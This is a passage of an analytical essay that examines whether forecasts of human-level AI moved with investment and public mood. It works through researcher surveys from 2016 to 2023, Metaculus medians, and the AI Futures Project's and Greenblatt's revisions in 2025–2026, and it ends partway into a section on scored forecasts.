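The boom collapsed at the end of the decade. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems failed in 1987, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. If forecasters of human-level AI had followed funding, they should have made fewer forecasts or predicted later dates.

More people began to publish forecast dates. Muehlhauser attributes 18 forecasts in the collection to a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of whom discussed AI and the future of humanity on the same internet mailing lists. Some of them may have been responding to the general enthusiasm for computers and the internet in the late 1990s, when AI itself was out of favour. We can't tell from the group's forecasts whether AI researchers had changed their minds, because most of its members were not AI researchers.

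### How few forecasts survive

Armstrong and Sotala analysed a collection of 95 predictions. Apart from the 1972 survey, only 11 of them were from before 1980. The survey had about six times that many respondents, but the collection listed it as a single prediction and mistakenly included it twice.

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned version came from three groups:

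| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| AI scientists writing before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who emerged in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Everyone else | 19 |

Muehlhauser gives 29 for the last group, but that would bring the total to 75.

The people who gathered the forecasts were also connected to two of these groups through their employer, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, one of its founders, had been active on one of the futurists' mailing lists, and the institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thinks that searchers who knew the machine learning community better might have found quite different forecasts. So a rise in the number of forecasts from one decade to the next may partly reflect where the searchers looked.

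This history includes five forecasts from the first 15 years and three from the next two decades, so any correlation with funding would depend on a few people. Good is the only early forecaster in it who gave a series of clear dates, and one person's change of mind can't show what a whole profession thought.

Surveys would be much better evidence, but Muehlhauser knew of none that asked experts about human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. That gap covers the funding cuts of the 1970s, the expert systems boom and the second AI winter. Researchers' median forecast could have moved to a later date in the 1970s, an earlier one in the 1980s and a later one again in the 1990s without any of these shifts appearing in two surveys taken 33 years apart.

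## Did researcher surveys move with the boom after 2012?

Since 2005, surveys of AI researchers have been frequent enough to compare expert opinion with investment in the field. The forecast date for human-level AI was almost the same in the main surveys of 2016 and 2022, although investment rose in most of the years between. In the 2023 survey, the date was 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the previous survey, along with many excited and worried news stories, so either new evidence or a change of mood could explain the shift.

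### The comparable surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identified 19 surveys, starting with one from 1972, that asked when AI would match people. All the combined forecasts were later than 2030, and most were between 2035 and 2050. In surveys since 2016, most were between 2040 and 2070. Forecasts therefore seem to have moved later as the boom grew, the opposite of what we would expect if they followed investors' enthusiasm.

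But these surveys used different definitions of human-level AI and sampled different people. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent their questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues later contacted everyone who had published at certain large conferences, most of whom don't work on AGI. If the earlier surveys included more AGI researchers, who tend to give earlier dates, the apparent shift after 2016 could partly reflect who was surveyed.

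The surveys in this table are easier to compare because they all drew on authors from the same two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added four more venues.

| Survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | 50% year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new respondents | 296 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
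| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, people from the 2016 survey | 49 | HLMI | 2076 | 57 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |

The new respondents in 2019 were forecasting an easier milestone than HLMI, since machines could fail at almost a tenth of the tasks and still qualify. Their date should have been earlier than the one the 2016 respondents gave for HLMI, but it was practically the same. Either these researchers were slightly more pessimistic than those questioned in 2016, or they paid little attention to the definition.

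Most of the researchers contacted did not reply. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors; 20% responded, and many of those skipped the forecasting questions. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) gave the 2023 response rate as 15% and suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this doesn't rule out such a bias, because two people of the same age and nationality can hold very different opinions about AI. The bias would distort the change between surveys only if the excitement of 2023 changed which kinds of researchers responded.

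### Rising investment and a steady date, 2016 to 2022

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, despite growing investment and rapid technical progress. Stanford HAI's figures imply that private investment in AI rose every year from about $5 billion in 2013 to about $125 billion in 2021, then fell to $91.9 billion in 2022. By 2024 it was $130 billion, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

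The steady date counts against the view that forecasts follow money, especially since researchers had good reason to take funding into account. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half the funding. Opinions varied widely, but overall the respondents thought funding had contributed substantially. Growing investment should therefore have brought their dates forward even if investors' excitement did not influence them. In 2016, however, they may already have expected this growth and allowed for it.

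Opinion did shift slightly, even though the forecast date held steady. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* pointed out that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 37 in 2022. AI Impacts later corrected the 2022 date from 2059 to 2060, which makes the wait 38 years. If respondents had repeated the 2016 answer of 45 years, the date would have moved to 2067.

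Even a careful forecaster who learned nothing new about the technology should have moved the date slightly later. Suppose that in 2016 someone gave HLMI a 5% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2061, with the probability rising by 1.2 percentage points a year around that date. In 2022 they know that the early arrival didn't happen, so they remove that 5% and scale up the rest. Their new 50% date is the year in which the old forecast reached

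0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 52.5%

That is about two years later, in 2063. A forecaster like this would need to have seen mildly encouraging progress to stay at about 2060. The numbers are too rough to support much more than that. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 date with another method of averaging, they got 2058 instead of 2061, a three-year difference that is larger than the one-year change.

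Zhang and colleagues also contacted the people who had taken part in 2016, and compared 49 people's answers to the same question just over three years apart. The group's date for HLMI moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. Newcomers to the field can't explain the change, because the same people answered both times. Investment was growing every year, so if these researchers had shared investors' growing optimism, their date should have moved earlier. But with only 49 people, the change wasn't statistically significant. It is weak evidence that researchers became more pessimistic, and somewhat better evidence that the boom had not made them much more optimistic.

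Forecasts for some specific tasks changed much more. In 2016 researchers expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest the cause may have been the transformer, a new neural network design that had greatly improved language models. Researchers seem to have noticed the progress in language without concluding that machines would soon do everything else. General excitement would more likely have affected both forecasts.

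### What researchers learned from ChatGPT

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, discussed the 13-year drop in the Future of Life Institute interview *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*. She thought ChatGPT was the most obvious cause, but the size of its effect surprised her because the forecast date had barely moved over the previous six years. She said AI is a large field, and researchers may not know what people in other parts of it are doing. They may also have changed their minds because public discussion made them think their colleagues had.

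The surveys offer some support for the second idea. In 2023, researchers were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Of those who answered, 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot. Their forecasts ranged widely, so many must have been wrong about what their colleagues thought. A year of constant public discussion could have corrected some of these impressions, or replaced them with the views of the most vocal people.

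Specialists in language models learned little technically from ChatGPT, because OpenAI had already offered similar models to software developers. But a researcher who worked on robots or medical images might have tried such a model for the first time in December 2022 and learned a great deal. GPT-4, released the following March, was a clear advance on anything the public had used before. So some of the 2023 revision may have been a late response to evidence that had existed for a year or two, and public excitement may have prompted researchers to look at it. If so, mood affected when researchers revised their forecasts, but not in which direction.

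The revision also needed less evidence than a change of 13 years suggests. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. If the probability rose evenly between those years, it was about 33% by 2047. The 2023 survey gave 50% for that same year. Bayes' rule, applied as if the combined forecast were one person's opinion, gives

new odds = (33 / 67) × 2 ≈ 1

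A result would therefore justify the change if it was twice as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by 2047 as in one where it does not.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 could plausibly have been that surprising. Experts had predicted that AI would need years to write a high school history essay, or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the two models did both within months of the survey. Most researchers surveyed in 2023 also said their area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. But they were answering during a boom, which may have affected how fast the progress seemed.

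### Language tasks and everything else

If enthusiasm caused the 2023 revision, researchers should have moved their dates earlier for nearly everything, including tasks that language models don't help with, whereas technical evidence should have moved the dates for language tasks most. Percentage cuts in the remaining wait are a fairer comparison than changes in years, because a task expected in five years can't move 13 years earlier. For HLMI, the 2022 survey's date of 2060 was 37 years away in 2023, and the new date of 2047 was 24 years away, a cut of about 35%.

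| Forecast | Date in the 2022 survey | Date in the 2023 survey | Cut in the remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a bestselling novel | About 2038 | About 2030 | 53% |
| Write simple Python programs | About 2027 | About 2025 | 50% |
| HLMI, 50% likely | 2060 | 2047 | 35% |
| Full automation of labour, 50% likely | 2164 | 2116 | 34% |
| HLMI, 10% likely | 2029 | 2027 | 33% |

The dates for the novel come from The Decoder. Those dates and the ones for programming are rounded, so the top two percentages are approximate. Still, researchers shortened their expected wait by about half for these two language tasks and by about a third for the three general milestones.

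The average task moved less than either, with its expected date coming forward by only a year. For a task that researchers had expected in 2030, that would cut the remaining wait from seven years to six, or 14%. Only 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier. If each task had been equally likely to move in either direction, at least 21 would have moved earlier about 5.5% of the time, so this isn't a strong sign that optimism spread to every subject. The pattern fits better with researchers having learned something about particular tasks.

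The general milestones are harder to explain this way. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date should depend mainly on the hardest ones, such as physical work in unfamiliar buildings. A language model's ability to write good essays gives little direct evidence of when a robot will be able to wire a house, which the 2023 respondents expected in 17 years. Yet they shortened the wait for HLMI by a larger proportion than the wait for the average task.

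There are technical explanations for this. Researchers may have concluded that AI would soon speed up AI research itself and so bring every other task closer. Some of the 32 tasks were also already feasible or nearly so, which left little room for their dates to move earlier. But forecasters also have fewer facts to rely on when a question is general, and stock analysts were most influenced by market sentiment when they had little information about a company. The 2023 results are what we would expect if evidence mostly determined the forecasts for specific tasks and mood also affected the general ones, but we can't tell from them how large the effect of mood was.

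Three other results suggest that researchers weren't simply becoming more enthusiastic. In 2023 they gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by a later date than they had in 2016, so they hadn't become more confident that it might happen very soon. They were also still too cautious about programming, expecting AI to write simple Python programs around 2025 when models could arguably do so already. Their answers about the risk of human extinction had changed much less than their forecast dates, despite a year of public alarm.

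### Newcomers and the wider choice of conferences

The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, so a different mix of people could in principle have produced the earlier date. Suppose that people like the 2022 respondents still gave HLMI a 33% chance of arriving by 2047. If the other respondents were all certain that it would arrive by then, they would have to make up a quarter of the 2023 sample to raise the average to 50%. If they gave it a more realistic 80% chance, they would have to make up more than a third.

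The field itself can't have changed that much in little more than a year, but it could have over longer periods. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, so many of them were probably not in the field when AI Impacts ran its first survey.

The new venues, however, could easily have supplied a third of the respondents. AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR to the original two. Grace said in her interview that the aim was to include AI researchers outside machine learning, and there is no obvious reason to expect earlier dates from them. Grace and colleagues also found that the new venues had no notable effect on opinion, so the venues are unlikely to have caused a 13-year change.

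### After the first excitement

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers, in December 2024 according to Todd. The results were published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the 2023 shift towards earlier dates lasted and was more than a brief reaction to ChatGPT. However, the expected date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics moved later, from about 2050 in the 2023 survey to about 2054 in this one.

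The revision lasted two years, but that is only modest evidence that it was justified, because the boom lasted too. Investment was higher in 2024 than in 2022, and in December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record on a test of research-level mathematics from 2% to 25%. In early 2024, before that survey, Grace said she wouldn't be very surprised if researchers' predicted dates moved later, though a move of ten years would surprise her more than the drop had.

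### What so few surveys can establish

The surveys can rule out a strong, steady effect of investment on forecasts. If each year of rising investment had brought the date for HLMI forward by two years, the five increases from 2017 to 2021 would have moved it from 2061 to 2051. The 2022 survey gave 2060, and the choice of averaging method is unlikely to explain a nine-year gap. A weaker effect, of a few months for each year of growth, would be too small to detect in these surveys.

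The expected wait in the ESPAI surveys fell from 45 years to 24 in seven years, so researchers cannot have been merely repeating the traditional answer of 15 to 25 years both times, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues left open in their RAND review. But 24 years is within the traditional range, so we could rule out habit altogether only if a later survey gave a clearly different wait.

A correlation between these forecast dates and investment would mean very little. Computing power, model size and the number of news stories about AI also grew over this period, and each would correlate with earlier forecasts about as well. Nearly all of the correlation would come from the single change in 2023, when a technical surprise, a surge of publicity and new commercial interest coincided.

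A survey in January 2023 could have separated some of these causes, but AI Impacts didn't question researchers again until October. By January, researchers had seen ChatGPT and the public's reaction to it, but most hadn't seen GPT-4. If their date for HLMI had already moved to 2047, the most likely causes would have been publicity and a first encounter with older technology. If it had still been near 2060, GPT-4 would probably explain more of the shift.

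## Why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

Surveys of AI researchers are too infrequent to show whether forecasts change before or after the mood does. In 2025 and 2026, however, named people published forecasts on known dates, and many explained their revisions. They gave mainly technical reasons for lengthening their timelines in 2025 and shortening them in 2026, and some made these changes before the public mood shifted. But the evidence was open to interpretation, and one popular argument for longer timelines looked much weaker within six months.

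### Two years of revisions

The excitement began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 and demonstrated o3 that December. The forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's test results were much better than people had expected. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away. In April the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and it reached a huge audience.

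Metaculus has a continuous record of what followed. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked its users to forecast that date, and about 1,800 have answered. Rob Wiblin (2026) gives the median for both Januaries in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The other figures come from copies of Metaculus pages, including one of a related question by Anthony (2020) and one kept on Longterm Wiki.

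| When | Median date for general AI on Metaculus |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | July 2031 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 |

The forecast date moved 28 months later in a year, then half that distance back in less than two months. The October figures, taken about two weeks apart, differ by four months, so small movements mean little. Even the large movements were small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In late October 2025, the middle range of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045, almost 17 years.

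The definition may also have reduced the swing. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that an AI must have robotic skills to qualify, but doesn't need to be able to work independently for long periods. Better coding agents, which caused much of the excitement in 2026, would therefore bring the forecast date forward only a little.

The AI Futures Project has published a more detailed record of how two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, revised their AGI forecasts. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One revision followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research.

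| When | Forecaster | Change in median date for AGI | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | Colleagues' argument about test scores |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Early dates from the group's first timelines model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to that model, and signs that AI slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to the end of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's reasoning |
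| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to 2030 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |

Newspapers made the move to later dates look larger than it was. Several compared 2027, the single year the group had thought most likely, with a new median. But Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

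### Fifteen forecasts

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts a wider group. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, found 13 people who had published at least two precise forecasts with some measure of uncertainty, and added Metaculus and its own forecast.

During 2025 only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier, while Wildeford, Amodei, Metaculus and others moved theirs later. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

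The chart is better evidence of which way forecasts moved than of when they moved. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four moments, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025", even though the mood had changed in between. FutureSearch defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, but it applied this definition loosely and admits that some of the forecasters had something rather different in mind.

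Anthropic's official forecast is hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's chart, which shows the company's head, Amodei, lengthening his timeline during 2025. In March of that year, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as the company's standing forecast.

The 15 forecasts are also not all independent, so a unanimous shift is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, and Kokotajlo cited Greenblatt's reasoning when he revised his date. Lifland attributes an earlier change, in mid-2024, partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

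### Wiblin's explanation for the longer timelines

Wiblin begins with how companies trained the reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks. They had some reason to, because earlier training in following instructions had carried over surprisingly well.

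During 2025 AI models became much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this unevenness had lengthened his own timeline, because it seemed to rule out one route to very fast progress.

Much of the improvement had also come from giving the models more time to think. Wiblin reported that this accounted for more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains. Earlier models had answered almost immediately, so companies could let them think for a minute. But there weren't enough chips in the world to allow ten or a hundred minutes for every ordinary question, so companies couldn't expect to repeat those gains soon.

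They could do more reinforcement learning instead, which would use computing power once, during training, rather than with every question. But a model may write hundreds of pages in one attempt and learn only whether its final answer was right, whereas a model that learns by predicting text gets feedback on every word. Toby Ord, a philosopher who analyses AI progress, estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently.

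Wiblin also describes a correction to a forecasting model. As AI improves, further improvements become harder to find, so companies may need increasing help from AI just to keep up their pace. The AI Futures Project left this out of its first model, and adding it moved the group's forecast dates back by one to two years. That revision didn't require a new test result or a change in public mood, although gloomy people may search harder for errors that made a forecast too early.

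These arguments are about how fast AI would improve from then on, so they can explain why forecasts lengthened in a year when, as Wiblin notes, relatively bullish forecasters had predicted test scores about right on average. But he wasn't confident in his own explanation. AI companies had repeatedly scaled up one method until the gains shrank, then found another, and he couldn't tell whether they would do so again.

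By July, Wiblin had largely withdrawn the argument about thinking time (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). Redwood Research had found that AI completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share didn't rise with task length. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

### Greenblatt's disappointment

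In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He explained which results had changed his estimates. Overall, he moved ten percentage points out of the years before 2029, five to 2029 through 2032 and five to later years.

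Greenblatt became more cautious even though progress had been faster than usual. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. But he had thought it quite plausible that models would reach a horizon of eight hours by August, and GPT-5's was little more than two. He also suspected that o3 had given progress a one-time boost, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days from then on.

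Greenblatt thought that AI research might speed up substantially once models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. For models to reach that point by the start of 2028, the length of task they could complete that reliably would have to double every 96 days. That would mean about nine doublings, or a 500-fold increase, compared with about five doublings, or a 32-fold increase, if each took 170 days. He gave the faster pace a roughly 25% chance, and expected full automation to take substantially more than a year after models reached that point.

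Someone who expected AI progress to beat the trend should lengthen their timeline when it only stays on trend. Without that expectation, a large revision while measured progress stays on trend would normally count against the technical explanation. Greenblatt had published his reasons for expecting very fast progress beforehand. Most Metaculus users had published no such reasons, so their move to later dates could reflect either the same disappointment or general gloom.

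### GPT-5 and the gloom of late 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, was on the existing trend, which had been unusually steep since the first reasoning models. Much of the public still considered GPT-5 a failure. According to Wiblin, the journalists and academics who believed that progress had stopped also tended to think that AI was useless at work and that the companies might go bankrupt at any moment. Talk of an AI bubble fitted these beliefs.

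The mood inside the industry was also poor by October. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade.

Some of the longer forecasts came before this gloom. In February, when excitement about reasoning models was still high, Kokotajlo moved his date later. Lifland did the same in July, a month before GPT-5 came out. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that language models were hard to use for ordinary work because they couldn't learn on the job as people do. Greenblatt published his revision just after GPT-5's release, but he told a reader of Redwood Research (2025) that the release had only prompted him to write it up. Most of his reasons came from earlier in the year.

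Other revisions are harder to separate from the gloom. Kokotajlo moved his date again in August and November, and Lifland moved his by two years in November. On Metaculus, nearly all of the change had happened by mid-October, but the available figures don't show how much of it came before GPT-5.

### Why the dates came forward again

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. In December tens of thousands of programmers announced that they could now let an AI agent do a substantial project by itself. Karpathy reversed his opinion and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

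Published forecasts took longer to change. In late January, Wiblin was still quoting a Metaculus forecast of November 2033, and the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's median as December 2030. Wiblin later called his January episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

Greenblatt made most of his revision in February and explained it in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations soon after Opus 4.5 had, which changed his view more than a single unexpectedly good model, because some variation is normal. In his own experiments on two large software projects, AI agents also did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, although the code was poor. The projects suited AI because it could easily check its results and keep correcting its mistakes. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such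 tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times as long.

He raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%, or perhaps 26% under a strict definition. As evidence against this change, he noted that AI still had poor judgement in many areas and that its judgement was improving more slowly than its other abilities. He warned that his numbers were unstable, since he had moved towards longer timelines in the previous week just by thinking about the question again.

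The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. New measurements had persuaded Kokotajlo that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland chose 4.5 months. The group also mentioned how fast Anthropic's revenue was growing, and gave a little weight to company researchers who kept saying that automation was near.

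The excitement among programmers therefore came before most of the revisions. Forecasters may have been waiting for measurements, or the excitement may have spread to them later. Greenblatt's experiments suggest that he, at least, was responding to what the models could do.

Forecasters who had lengthened their timelines because AI couldn't learn on the job had less reason to shorten them. Wiblin knew of no visible progress on that problem before the new agents arrived. Those who shortened their timelines anyway must have either decided the problem mattered less than they had thought or followed everybody else.

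### The panel that hardly moved

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers many more people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members in summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

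| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Large changes on the panel were thus almost evenly split between increases and decreases, in the same spring that every revision in FutureSearch's record went in one direction.

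Superforecasters began well below the experts and closed about half the gap. Rapid progress may have surprised them more because they had expected less. They may also have moved towards the experts' opinions, which the institute published in *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

The LEAP panel's views may be less steady than they look, because its two measurements came before and after the gloom of late 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and the end of 2029 that August. It reached December 2030 in January 2026 and was back to about mid-2029 by April. Anyone who had asked him only in summer 2025 and spring 2026 would have seen a change of a year or less. LEAP's members could have lengthened and then shortened their forecasts in a similar way without the results showing it. The panel's scale also measures AI's importance in 2040, and a fifth of a point on it can't be converted into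 years.

In 2026 the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, but there is no earlier forecast to compare. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

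These dates are earlier because they assume that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falling before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40%. Under the same assumption, the experts put the probability of AGI by 2065 at 75%. If this conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of different answers, but it is almost three decades later than Kokotajlo's dates.

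### From summer to late 2026

Excitement about AI kept growing after April, but forecast revisions became smaller for a time. In July, Wiblin estimated that everything he had learned in 2026 had shortened his timeline by about a year. That included failures, such as an AI running a café in Stockholm that had reduced its bank balance from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them.

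In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the AI Futures Project's dates only slightly earlier. It introduced a calculation based on uplift. If u is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, the calculation assumes that u − 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 when AI could replace the programmers, and that u − 1 doubled every five months. It would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

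5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo used the slower rate partly because Lifland and Greenblatt believed growth was slower. In this case deference made a forecast later in the middle of a boom.

The three forecasters who wrote the update admitted that they might have chosen such numbers with a subconscious bias towards their existing views. They also decided that all their forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Some had already assumed this, but the change should make the others' dates a little earlier even without new evidence.

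Bolder forecasts were circulating by October. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027", without defining the term. That omission will make the prediction much harder to grade than his ten from the previous year, which he had marked as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

The forecasts shortened again in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Wiblin had written in July that it would be a "big deal" if Anthropic's next release showed such a speedup, so at least this reason wasn't one that people thought of afterwards. Lifland and colleagues now thought AI was about as likely as not to surpass top human experts before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo's median for much the same milestone had been almost three years later.

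### How well each explanation fits

Technical evidence best explains why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026. Forecasters could name the results that had changed their minds, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had already begun to lengthen their forecasts when the public turned against AI. When programmers became excited in December 2025, several forecasters waited for further models and measurements. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt did not give public gloom about GPT-5 or the supposed bankruptcy of AI companies as a reason for their revisions.

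The size of the revisions is harder to justify, because the evidence was compatible with a wide range of dates. People could see GPT-5 as reassuring or disappointing, depending on what they had hoped for. The gloomy mood that autumn made it easy to accept that the gains from thinking time would soon run out, and few people seem to have checked whether the cost of completed tasks was really rising relative to human wages. Mood may have influenced which arguments they examined closely, even if they never gave it as a reason.

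Differences in wording and in who answered can explain most of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. These differences also sometimes exaggerated the change in forecasts, but they can't explain why the same people reversed direction on almost the same question.

There is a way to look for overreaction. If a rational forecaster gives an event probability p, the squares of their successive revisions should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain they are. Greenblatt's estimate for the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and then to about 26%:

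0.10² + 0.11² ≈ 0.022

Over the same period his uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. He changed his mind twice and ended up no more certain than before. This is consistent with overreaction, but a rational person will sometimes do the same, because the rule holds only on average. A proper test would need many forecasters' probabilities for a fixed date, and most of the people in FutureSearch's record are known for their median forecasts instead.

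## Were forecasts made during booms too optimistic?

Most of the scored forecasts from the present boom gave dates that were too late, whereas they should have been too early if enthusiasm inflates AI forecasts. The scored forecasts are about results that can be checked within a few years, such as test scores and revenue, because forecasts of AGI have not come due.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

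Researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right, on average, about when AI would be able to do specific tasks. Levermore (2023) graded their forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability that someone gave an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or AI to arrive sooner by the same factor (0.29).

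In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so the errors on those questions may have little to do with AI.

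The 169 experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated AI progress. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across that question and three benchmarks, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

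Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated carbon capture. The experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture. However, private investment in AI fell in 2022, so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts made at the height of a boom.

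### The optimists of early 2025

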